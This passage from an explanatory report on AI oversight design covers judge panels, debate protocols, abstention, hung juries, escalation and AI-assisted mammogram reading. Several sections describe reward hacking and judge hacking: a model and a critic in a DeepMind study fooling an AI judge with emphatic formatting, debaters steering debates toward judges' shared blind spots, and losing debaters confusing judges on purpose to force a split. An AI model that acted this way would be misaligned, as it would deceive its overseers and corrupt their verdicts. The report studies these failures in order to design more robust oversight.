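| 7 copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| 3 copies, must agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 copies, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 diverse judges, free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 diverse judges, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

None of these panels became significantly more accurate after the debate, and seven judges did not do significantly better than three. The averages don't show how much the result depended on one judge. When four of the seven copies held the true belief, the majority vote after the debate was right 91.9% of the time. When the researchers changed one of those four beliefs and left everything else the same, the vote was right 20.7% of the time.

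Requiring the judges to agree significantly lowered their panels' accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%, and left these panels significantly less accurate than the other three-judge panels of copies. Judges in the minority were far more likely to give way when they had to agree (54%) than when they didn't (25%). However, about 4% of the panels (about 16) never agreed, and Carro and colleagues counted those as wrong. The whole drop in accuracy amounts to 19 panels, so much of it may come from deadlock. A designer who treats "no agreement" as a separate outcome would see a smaller drop in accuracy.

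Free discussion significantly improved accuracy only in diverse panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of copies of the same model, minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer more often than minority judges who were wrong switched to the right one (16.5% against 8.6% in panels of seven). In diverse panels of seven, only 11.1% of minority judges who were right switched, compared with 27.8% of those who were wrong. So discussion among different models did more than move judges toward the majority view.

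Still, the six-point gain may overstate the improvement in the panel's verdict. For free discussion, Carro and colleagues measured the accuracy of individual judges. If five of seven judges are right and the other two join them, individual accuracy rises from 71% to 100%, but the majority verdict stays the same. The researchers also did not have the diverse panels vote without discussion, so we don't know whether voting would have done as well. And because the diverse judges differed in both model and profile, we can't tell which of the two mattered.

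Confidence was also a worse guide to accuracy among these AI judges than among people. The AI judges were more confident in answers that fitted their assigned belief, whether or not those answers were right, so the misinformed judges were least confident when they were correct. This is a good reason to check AI judges' stated confidence against their accuracy before weighting their votes by it.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes an AI jury with an unexplained bias. The jury judged 60 debates between AI models and chose the side opposing the motion in 71.7% of them, although the researchers had tried to balance the topics. Only 38.3% of its decisions were unanimous. Frequent disagreement among judges therefore does not guarantee that their errors cancel out. The researchers did not rely on this jury for their main findings.

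### Judge hacking

The AI debaters in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues followed instructions and did not learn from the verdicts. Debaters trained on verdicts could learn what errors a particular judge makes. Winning a judge's approval by exploiting those errors, rather than by being right, is called *judge hacking*. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* compares it to finding a bug in the human judge.

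*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes how a model learned to fool an AI judge. Researchers at Google DeepMind first trained a single model to solve mathematical problems and rewarded it when the judge accepted its solution. They instructed the judge in this setup to "ignore persuasive language", but the model's rewards kept rising while its share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell. When they added a second model to criticise each solution, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. This closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers.

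But the critic learned to hack the judge too, by writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that the solution had a catastrophic flaw. In early runs, accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited the length of the critic's visible output. They worry that the limit may also keep the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. Seven copies of this judge would probably have been fooled by many of the same tricks.

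UK AISI lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human supervision. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris argues that debaters can steer a debate towards the questions on which its judge makes such errors. As a partial remedy, he proposes *debate by jury*, in which several people judge each debate. A jury helps if its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but combining their votes can make the result worse if they share a bias. Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop the proposal in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues took as a starting point for their experiment.

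A simple model shows how debaters can change the value of a panel by steering the debate toward the judges' shared blind spot. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions but only 10% of the time on questions in the blind spot, and the judges err independently on any given question. Normally, 2% of questions fall in the blind spot, but debaters who learn where it is can raise those questions more often.

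| Share of debates in the blind spot | One judge right | Majority of seven right | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 95% | 0.06 |
| 25% | 63% | 73% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 45% | 48% | 0.49 |
| 75% | 28% | 24% | 0.46 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.3% | 0 |

A developer who tests these judges on ordinary questions will find a correlation of 0.06 between their errors, which makes the panel equivalent to more than five independent votes. After the debaters are trained, the same panel could be equivalent to only about two. It still does better than one judge until about 63% of debates fall in the blind spot, and worse beyond that. In the last row, the errors are uncorrelated again but the majority is nearly always wrong, so a low correlation doesn't by itself show that the panel is reliable. A developer should therefore measure both accuracy and correlation on the questions that trained debaters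 raise.

Diversity among judges can make blind spots harder to exploit. If each of seven judges has a blind spot covering 2% of questions, and these overlap only by chance, then about five questions in a million fall into the blind spots of four or more judges. A debater who needs a majority must find one of those questions, though a system that can search through a very large number of arguments may still manage to. But if the defender needs all seven votes, a dishonest critic has to mislead only one judge, and about 13% of questions fall into at least one blind spot. Requiring unanimity therefore makes it much easier to trick the panel into ruling against the defender.

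Carro and colleagues could not test this defence because their debaters argued for assigned statements and could not choose a question that suited them. They say their results concern average performance, while Voudouris, Witte and Akata care most about the worst claims a debater could reach.

There is some evidence that looking at a case several times can protect an AI judge from being misled, even without debate. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes an experiment in which AI agents choose which parts of an image to show a judge. When the judge was fixed, a lone consultant became more misleading as it grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate. But debate was barely more accurate than combining the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. When the judge trained alongside the agents, debate was about as effective as consultancy. The task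 is much simpler than judging a report, so the results give little indication of how well a human jury would resist trained debaters.

### Tolerating a fraction of wrong answers

A designer can also try to change the debate so that a limited number of human errors cannot decide it. Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of the questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

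In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. The debate breaks the statement down into smaller questions for people to answer. Bob may choose a set of questions on which he distrusts those answers, and may replace any answer in the set with whatever he likes. The only restriction is on the size of the set:

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ,

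where R(x) = 1 means that Bob rejects the human answer to x. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any ε-fraction of errors.

Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions about the report, and ε is 1%. Bob can then overwrite ten answers. If Alice's case that the summary is accurate depends on every one of twenty answers, Bob can break it by changing one. She is sure to win if she has eleven arguments that share no questions, because Bob can break at most ten. A true statement that rests on a single table will lose. The protocol therefore allows some wrong rejections in order to prevent wrong approvals.

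Bob cannot write down his verdict on every possible question in advance. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff whether to reject each answer. Cliff returns to his saved state after every question, so he can't adapt his rejections to his earlier replies. The developer also asks him about random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to work out a great deal before the debate begins.

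Choosing the distribution μ is harder. If the developer uses the questions people ordinarily receive, trained debaters may concentrate on the few that people get wrong, as in the model of the jury. The developer could instead use the questions that trained debaters raise, which are easy to record, but would still have to assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of them.

In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. He also doubted that Alice could win often enough. The answers that bear on one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all the answers people give. If Bob chooses his set after seeing the topic of the dispute, he can overwrite them all. In our example, if μ covers questions about thousands of reports, every answer about this one could fall within Bob's 1%. Alice would then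 win only if she could prove her case without relying on any human answers.

Irving replied to the first objection that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with more time, and check the ordinary answers against them. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε near the highest value that still allows useful work, whether or not that value is safe.

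Panels can supply part of the missing measurement by giving a minimum error rate for the judges. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and seven judges split 4–3, at least three of them are wrong. If 5% of questions produce such a split and the judges are unanimous on the rest, at least 2.1% of individual answers are wrong. Irving's protocol needs a maximum, however, and this figure leaves out every question on which all seven judges make the same mistake. To estimate a maximum, the developer would have to give a sample of the unanimous answers to the slower and more expert teams that Irving suggests.

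## Returning no verdict

A designer who does not trust a 4–3 vote can decline to return a verdict, which is called *abstention*. The regulator then gets no answer about the summary, or a developer collecting training data has one fewer case. Abstention avoids some wrong verdicts but also loses some right ones, so the designer needs a rule for when to abstain.

### When to abstain

Suppose a right verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and no verdict costs c. If the majority is right with probability q, accepting its verdict costs 1 − q on average. The protocol should therefore answer only when

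q ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied when a machine that reads printed characters should return no answer. If seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority in a 4–3 split is 60% likely to be right, so the protocol should abstain when c is below 0.4.

If a designer wrongly assumes that the judges err independently, the protocol will return a verdict too often. When the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, as in the model Yang and colleagues use, the majority in a 4–3 split is only 53% likely to be right, and a unanimous panel only 75%. If c is below 0.25, the protocol should therefore return no verdict even when that panel is unanimous.

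The rule changes slightly when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the regulator assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong approval, 1/9 to a wrong rejection, and 0.05 to no verdict. She should approve a summary that is at least 95% likely to be accurate, reject one that is at most 45% likely to be, and otherwise abstain. With the same independent judges and even odds beforehand, she would abstain if they voted four to three for the summary, but reject it if they voted four to three against.

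Two measures describe how an abstaining protocol performs. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which it returns a verdict, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those verdicts that are right. For seven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, they trade off as follows:

| The panel answers | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | 100% | 71% |
| Splits of 5–2 or wider | 52% | 81% |
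| Splits of 6–1 or wider | 18% | 89% |
| Unanimous votes only | 3% | 94% |

A protocol can also abstain when the judges are unsure. When Carro and colleagues kept only the most confident 27.6% of individual judgments made after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%.

*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention in an AI model that decides whether social media posts are sexist. Six people had labelled each post. The model was correct on 82.8% of the 692 test posts. The researchers gave each post a reliability score, based mainly on how far the six people agreed and how confident the model was. On the half of the posts with the highest scores, the model was correct 96.2% of the time.

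But a system that already has six human labels for a post has little need for a model's verdict. When the researchers instead predicted the level of agreement from the text, accuracy on the chosen half was 88.7%, barely above the 87.9% they got using the model's confidence alone. A more conventionally trained version of the model reached 95.1% using only its own confidence. A designer should therefore check whether the judges' disagreement adds anything to cheaper signals, such as the model's confidence, before paying for the labels needed to measure it.

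With the full reliability score, the model abstained on 59–66% of the posts in each category of sexism, but on none of the 143 posts outside those categories. If undecided posts stay online, most of the sexist ones will stay up.

### Whether doing nothing is safe

Chow's rule takes the penalty for abstaining as given. Irving and Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that abstaining is usually tolerable. They expect some disagreements to persist even among people who have all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, so they do not require an aligned AI system to know every answer. When a question depends on a disagreement between people, the system can choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or return the question to people for more deliberation. If a decision might be catastrophic, people can wait and gather more data. Inaction may not be the best choice,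 but they call it "hopefully safe" because it matches a world without powerful AI.

The first of these options would often settle a dispute about a summary. If the three dissenters object that the summary omits the table on page 212, the regulator can attach the table without anyone having to decide whether the original summary was accurate.

Irving and Askell also give an example where inaction is a bad choice. A driver whose brakes have failed may not know whether to dodge left or right around an obstacle, but has to choose quickly. In Chow's rule, this means c is above 0.5. The likelier of two possible answers is always at least 50% likely to be right, so the driver should never abstain. Similarly, if the 400-page report concerns a suspected gas leak, another week of deliberation may do more harm than a wrong verdict today.

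Inaction can also favour one side. If a company needs a permit to build a new chemical plant, no verdict on the summary means no permit, which protects the neighbours and costs the company money. If the plant is already running and the question is whether to close it, no verdict keeps it open. For the permit, requiring six votes out of seven to return any verdict has the same effect as requiring six approvals. With independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, 84% of accurate summaries would not lead to a permit. The regulator should therefore ask what will happen if the panel returns no verdict, and how bad that would be if the summary is accurate and if it isn't.

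The comparison with a world without powerful AI is most convincing before anyone deploys the system. Once an AI system controls a plant's cooling, abstaining on its proposed change to the settings does not bring back the human operators. Inaction is a good fallback for the regulator only if she has already arranged for the plant to be safe while she waits.

### What happens when a jury hangs

Courts have long experience of *hung juries*, which cannot agree on a verdict. By the 1990s, some American commentators blamed them on unreasonable jurors, and prosecutors in California wanted to stop requiring unanimous verdicts. The National Center for State Courts studied the problem for four years. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002), its report, found that juries hung in an average of 6.2% of trials across 30 mostly urban state jurisdictions between 1996 and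 1998. Rates ranged from 0.1% to 14.8%, partly because courts defined a hung jury differently. In federal criminal trials, the average was 2.5% between 1980 and 1997.

The researchers also surveyed judges, lawyers and jurors in 382 serious criminal trials in four courts. Juries hung on at least one charge in 46 of them. Most of these juries were evenly or almost evenly split on their first vote. By the end, only 42% of the hung juries with a recorded final vote had one or two holdouts, so allowing verdicts with up to two dissenters would still have left most of them hung.

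Hannaford-Agor and colleagues identified a main cause for 43 of the 46 hung juries. The cause was weak evidence in 27, doubt about police testimony in seven, concern that the law or the outcome was unfair in another seven, and case complexity in two. Conflict among the jurors contributed to 13 deadlocks but was never the main cause. These classifications are rough, because the researchers did not have several people code each case independently and chose weak evidence when they could find no other explanation. But judges and jurors also rated the evidence as closer in trials that ended in a hung jury, which suggests that many deadlocks reflected hard cases.

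Encouraging a deadlocked jury to try again made no visible difference. Twenty juries that reported trouble received an instruction to reconsider their positions, and ten of them reached a verdict on every charge, as did eight of the 16 that received no help. The samples are too small to rule out a modest effect, and judges may have given the instruction to the juries that were most stuck.

A hung jury seldom meant that the case stayed undecided. Nine counties reported what followed 453 hung juries:

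| What happened next | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trial before a new jury | 32.0% |
| Guilty plea | 31.8% |
| Dismissal | 21.6% |
| Trial before a judge alone | 2.4% |
| Other outcomes | 12.1% |

Of the cases that went to a new jury, 69% ended in conviction, 19% in acquittal and 8% in another hung jury, almost the same proportions as in first trials. The researchers take this as evidence against the popular belief that one or two unreasonable jurors had prevented a conviction. However, prosecutors chose which cases to retry, and they may have dropped the weakest or settled them by a plea. We therefore can't infer from the retrials how a second jury would have decided the other cases.

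The table shows why an oversight panel should decide in advance who takes over when its judges return no verdict. In the courts, it was usually the prosecutor and the defendant, who reconsidered their chances of winning and settled or dropped the case. An AI developer could send the case to more judges, but if nobody is assigned to do that, the AI system or a hurried employee may end up deciding it.

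### Leaving split cases out of training

A developer collecting training data can abstain more easily, because no one is waiting for a decision about a particular summary. It discards the split cases and trains on the rest. For example, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot that sometimes offers a picture without being asked. Its developers kept only the training examples where reviewers largely agreed that a picture was appropriate at that point and that the request to the image generator fitted the conversation.

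Judges split most often on hard or contested cases, so discarding those cases gives the system the least training where it may need the most. It can also make the remaining labels less accurate on the questions that mislead judges. In the earlier example where one summary in five relies on a misleading table, discarding every 4–3 split raises the share of majority labels that are right from 80% to 84%. Among the misleading summaries, it lowers that share from 13% to 4%, because it removes the cases where three or four of the seven judges noticed the problem and leaves mostly those where at least five missed it.

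Wang and colleagues tested this kind of filter on their sexism data. They trained GPT-4o with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another without a separate reward model. Their reliability ranking depended mostly on how much the six annotators agreed. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

| Posts used for training | Number | F1 score |
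|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |
| Most reliable 30%, all unanimous | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Most reliable half | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| Only 3–3 splits | 665 | 0.653 |

The model learned as much from the unanimous posts as from the full set because the task was easy enough to learn from less data. Filtering by agreement had no detectable benefit. A random half of the data worked about as well as the most reliable half, and Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in any of the five comparisons of this kind that they ran across models and datasets.

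Training the model only on 3–3 splits made it perform worse than no training. This is weak evidence that contested posts are useless, because a 3–3 vote has no majority and the developer had to pick a winner anyway. In a smaller test with 554 posts and a small Llama model, training on unanimous posts did worse than training on random ones (0.512 against 0.543). The penalty disappeared when the researchers kept the original mix of agreement levels. A second small model showed no significant difference.

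A larger cost appeared in an experiment on chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses on five-point scales. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings and handled disagreement in five ways:

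| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only cases with full agreement | −0.039 |

Raters differed on about 85% of the responses, so the last method could use only about 15% of them. It may have done poorly largely because it had so little data, and a comparison with a random sample of the same size would have tested this. The measure also scores models on being less toxic, not on giving right answers. Still, a developer whose judges often disagree will lose data in the same way, whatever the method's effect per case. Ali and colleagues' results give that developer a strong reason to try averaging the ratings before trying to discard responses.

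Some filters do improve training. According to *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a reward model trained only on "robust" preference pairs led to better results than one trained on the full, noisy dataset. That filter did not sort pairs by human votes, though, so it could keep a pair that judges would split on and drop one they would agree on. Developers can also filter out judges rather than cases, but this may change what a model learns from the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, average harm ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100.

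These experiments suggest discarding a case that splits the judges when the developer has reason to think the disagreement came from careless mistakes, and when similar cases remain in the data. If the judges disagree on nearly every summary with a particular kind of omission, discarding those summaries would remove almost all examples of that omission from training.

### Why a losing debater wants a split

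Abstention also affects what AI debaters learn. Suppose the winner of a debate scores 1, the loser scores −1, and both score 0 when the panel returns no verdict. A debater that expects to lose would then gain by confusing the judges. It might bury a decisive quotation under twenty irrelevant ones, or use "accurate" in two senses.

Confusing the judges is also easier than persuading them. If a panel abstains on 4–3 splits, a debater who is losing 6–1 can escape defeat by winning over two judges, whereas under majority rule it would need three. It doesn't have to give them a consistent story, since different judges can have different doubts.

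American criminal trials create a similar incentive. A defence lawyer who expects a conviction has reason to prefer a hung jury, because about a fifth of the hung cases in the nine counties ended in dismissal. In the four-court study, jurors on hung juries rated the defence lawyers as more skilful relative to the prosecutors than other jurors did. This difference may reflect weak prosecution cases as much as skilful efforts to create doubt.

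A designer can penalize both debaters slightly for a split, or count a split as a loss for the side with the *burden of proof*, meaning the side that has to establish its claim. To compare these rules, suppose an honest defender correctly argues that a summary is accurate. If the critic argues normally, the defender wins 70% of the time, loses 10%, and gets no verdict in 20%. If the critic tries to confuse the judges, the defender wins 30%, still loses 10%, and gets no verdict in 60%.

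| Effect of no verdict | Defender's average score | Score if the critic causes confusion | Critic's gain from confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both score 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both score −0.2 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| The defender loses | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| The critic loses | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The small penalty reduces the critic's incentive by only a fifth. To remove the incentive, the designer would have to penalize a split as heavily as a defeat, and the honest defender would then receive the full penalty for confusion that someone else caused.

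A penalty may also discourage debaters from defending true answers that are hard to judge. Suppose a debater can choose which answer to defend. The true one wins 50% of the time, loses 10%, and splits the panel in the other 40%, while a popular false one wins 65% and loses 35%. Without a penalty for splits, the true answer scores 0.4 on average and the false one 0.3. Once the penalty exceeds 0.25, the false answer scores higher.

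The designer also has to distinguish a split among the judges from agreement between the debaters. Irving and Askell note that ties should be common if truth is the winning strategy, because a debater who disputes a true statement would lose. If both debaters say that the summary is accurate, the protocol should not penalize either of them for the lack of a winner.

Assigning the burden of proof to one side is a better deterrent to deliberate confusion, but only for that side. If a split counts against the defender, a dishonest defender gains nothing by causing one, while a dishonest critic gains twice as much as it would with no repair. If the burden falls on the critic, these incentives reverse, and a flawed summary can survive because its defender muddled the evidence. The designer must therefore decide which mistake would be worse. Most American states that use juries for death sentences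 put this burden on the prosecution, so the defendant receives life imprisonment if the jury cannot agree on death. A few hold a new hearing before another jury instead.

The regulator would probably put the burden of proof on the summary's defender, because a wrongly approved plant is worse than a delayed one. To limit the critic's advantage, she could require the critic to name a page and state what the summary gets wrong there, and dismiss the objection if the judges split on whether that page supports it. A critic that muddled the evidence would then weaken its own objection. This rule would put an honest critic at a disadvantage when the summary's fault is spread over many pages, for instance if the summary correctly reports each test it mentions but leaves out so many failures that the plant looks safe.

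## Sending a divided case to further judges

The designer can send the 4–3 split on for further review, which is called *escalation*, instead of withholding a verdict. The three forms of escalation are asking more judges of the same kind, asking a better judge or one with more time, and asking for more argument about the point that divides the panel.

More judges of the same kind add information slowly. Suppose they err independently and are each right 60% of the time, and the designer keeps adding them to the divided panel until one side leads by five votes. The leading side will then be right 88% of the time, but reaching that lead takes about 18 more judges on average. A single specialist who is right 90% of the time is slightly more accurate.

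### Calling a third judge only when two differ

In the simplest scheme, two judges review each case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if they differ, a third judge decides. Two independent judges who are each right with probability p differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the scheme uses on average

2 + 2p(1 − p)

judgments per case. When p is 0.8, this is 2.32. The verdict is always the one that a majority of three would return, because a third vote can't change the outcome once two judges agree. Either way, it is right 89.6% of the time.

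A panel of seven can save work in the same way by voting one at a time and stopping once four judges agree. At p = 0.6 this takes 5.7 judgments on average instead of seven. But the designer loses the evidence in the full panel's margin, since a 4–0 start could have ended as 7–0 or 4–3.

The saving also depends on how much time the third judgment takes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* assumes that settling a disagreement between two readers of a mammogram takes as much staff time as five ordinary readings. At that rate, the scheme with p = 0.8 takes as much time per case as 2 + 5 × 0.32 = 3.6 ordinary judgments, more than having three judges vote on every case. It saves time only if the first two judges disagree on fewer than one case in five.

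A more skilled third judge improves the verdicts up to a limit. With a third judge who is right 95% of the time, the scheme is right in 94.4% of cases. Even a third judge who is never wrong raises this only to 96%, because in the other 4% the first two judges make the same mistake and nobody calls the third.

### Checking cases on which the judges agree

Shared errors make this blind spot larger. In the earlier example, one summary in five relies on a misleading table, and each judge reaches the right verdict on 30% of those summaries and 80% of the others. Two judges then split on 34% of all summaries and agree on the wrong verdict on 13%. A third judge who sees only the split cases would leave that 13% uncorrected, even if that judge were perfect. A designer who knew only how often the judges split, and assumed that they erred independently, would estimate that they agree on the wrong verdict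 less than 5% of the time.

The remedy is to send the third judge a random sample of the agreed cases as well. In this example, about 20% of the agreed verdicts are wrong, compared with the 7% expected if the judges' errors were independent, so a few hundred cases would be enough to detect the problem. The review corrects only the cases in the sample, and its main use is to reveal the misleading table. The designer can then escalate every summary that relies on such a table, whether or not the judges agree.

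A reviewer who works the same way as the first two judges may repeat their mistake, so the reviewer needs a different method, such as reading the whole report. Mixing the sampled cases with the split ones and hiding the earlier verdicts would also help, since a reviewer who knows that two colleagues agreed may defer to them.

### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening provides the best field evidence on using a third judge. In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 13 of 46 English centres used a third reader for arbitration and 33 used a group that had to reach consensus. Unlike jury researchers, screening researchers can follow the women for years and find out who had cancer.

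*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women in England. The first reader alone wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration reduced the recall rate to 4.08%. The second reader alone noticed 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers detected. Double reading with arbitration therefore found more cancers than a single reader while recalling fewer women. The extra invasive cancers were smaller and tended to be of lower grade, which could mean that the second reader caught them early or that they were less dangerous.

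*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) describes more fully what happens to split cases. The study followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years. Two radiologists scored each mammogram independently and discussed it if either saw anything suspicious. If they still disagreed, they consulted a third.

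| First readings | Women | Recalled after discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both suspicious | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 |
| Split | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 |
| Both clear | 437,096 | 0 | 0 |

The radiologists split on 7.4% of the women, and those cases contained 23% of the cancers found at screening. Dismissing every split case would have missed all 697 of those cancers. Recalling every one would have sent another 27,008 women for tests, more than doubling total recalls. Discussion avoided most of the unnecessary tests, but women whose cases the radiologists had discussed and dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of developing cancer before the next screening, compared with women whom both radiologists had cleared at once. The original suspicion was therefore still informative after the radiologists had overruled it, which is a good reason for an oversight protocol to keep the first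 verdicts on record.

Of the 911 cancers that appeared between screenings, 735 never reached a discussion because both radiologists had cleared the earlier mammogram. Another 117 had been discussed and dismissed. Not all of the 735 were mistakes, because some tumours grow after the screening. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–25% of such cancers were visible on the earlier image to someone who knew of the later diagnosis. At that rate, both radiologists would have missed a cancer that was visible in hindsight in roughly 150 to 180 of the 735 cases.

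English data show the same pattern. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers 401,682 women whose two readers did not see each other's decisions and split on 3.6% of cases. Among the 6,856 women who had cancer by the next screening, three years later, both readers had cleared 2,925 and had split on 680. If the readers had missed these cancers independently, both would have cleared only about 1,550. Cancers that were not yet visible explain some of the difference, but a third reader who reviews only split cases can't catch any of the 2,925.

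A screening programme can use an AI system to look for cancers its readers missed, instead of relying on a random sample. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (the GEMINI study), an AI system chose 1,345 cases for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers, or one for every 122 cases reviewed. Choosing cases this way is more efficient than random review if the AI system can recognise what the readers missed. However, it gives no estimate of how many mistakes both the readers and the AI system miss, so a designer would still want a small random sample.

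A panel's designer should also hide the first judge's verdict from the second. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that mammogram readers who can't see their colleague's decision recall more women and find more cancers than those who can.

### When an AI system is one of the two readers

Britain has too few radiologists, so researchers are testing whether an AI system could replace the second reader of mammograms. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They kept the original first reader's decision, replaced the second reader's with a Google system's, and had pairs drawn from 22 human readers arbitrate. The same group re-arbitrated the original human decisions for comparison. The table gives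 the share of each group of women selected for recall. Before arbitration, a woman counts as selected if either reader recalled her.

| Women | Two people: before | after | Person and AI: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancer found before the next screening | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
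| No cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

After arbitration, the person and the AI system did about as well as two people. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. But more cases needed arbitration. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the share rose from 3.9% to 9.4%.

The AI system had flagged many cancers that the original readers would not find for months or years, but the arbitrators dismissed most of these warnings. They overruled it in 93 cases where the woman had cancer. They were often right to distrust it, since they also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, and in 36 of the 84 overruled cancer cases with a known location it had marked the wrong place. But in the other 48 it had correctly marked at least one cancer. The system drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave no reasons or confidence scores,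 so the arbitrators had little help in telling correct warnings from false ones.

A panel with one dissenter who has found page 212 could fail in the same way if it sends the next judge only the votes. The designer should require each judge to send a reason and a page number with the verdict, so that the next judge can check them.

### From AI judges to people

An AI system can also decide which cases people need to see. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, describes systems that determine how many people, if any, read each mammogram. Such a system is a *cascade*, in which a cheap judge handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Its reliability depends on the confidence threshold the designer sets.

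Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to set it with a statistical guarantee. Let f(x) be the AI judge's verdict on case x, and c(x) its confidence. The protocol accepts the verdict only if c(x) is at least λ, and the method chooses λ so that

P(f(x) = human verdict | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here α is the highest rate of disagreement with people that the designer will tolerate. The designer first collects human verdicts on a few hundred cases. The designer then starts with a very strict threshold, lowers it step by step, and calculates at each step how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. The designer sets λ to the last threshold before this upper limit exceeds α. Suppose a threshold accepts 300 cases, and the AI judge disagrees with people on 35 of them, or 11.7%. With 90% confidence, the true rate is at most about 14%, so this threshold passes if α is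 15%.

Jung and colleagues compute the confidence score by simulating annotators. They show the AI judge a few examples of one annotator's preferences, ask it for a verdict, and repeat this with examples from up to five annotators. Confidence is low when the verdicts differ.

The study tested a cascade of three models, from the small Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of the pairs. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade returned a verdict on 63.2% of the pairs and met its target in 91% of 1,000 trials, about the rate the method guarantees. With a target of 80%, a cheaper version covered 77.6% of the pairs at about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. People also disagreed more on the cases the cascade left undecided, agreeing with their own majority 82% of the time on those and 90% on the rest.

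Jung and colleagues left the remaining cases without a verdict, but a developer could send them to a human panel. The guarantee would still cover only the cases that the AI judges decided. It covers agreement with the human majority, which may be wrong. It also holds only on average, so the AI judges could fail on every summary with a certain kind of omission and still meet the target. Finally, it assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The target was still met when the answers came from different chatbots, but a debater trained to win might learn to produce cases on which an AI judge is confident and wrong.

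The second judge in a cascade also has to be right where the first is wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested cascades from inexpensive classifiers to language models on nine sets of human-labelled judgments. Most cascades could match the best language-model judge for less than half its cost. But with low-priced language models as the second judge, no cascade beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. On one classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

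The main reason to put people at the end of a cascade is that they may make mistakes on different cases than AI judges do, but neither study tested whether this is true.

### Reviewer or one more voter

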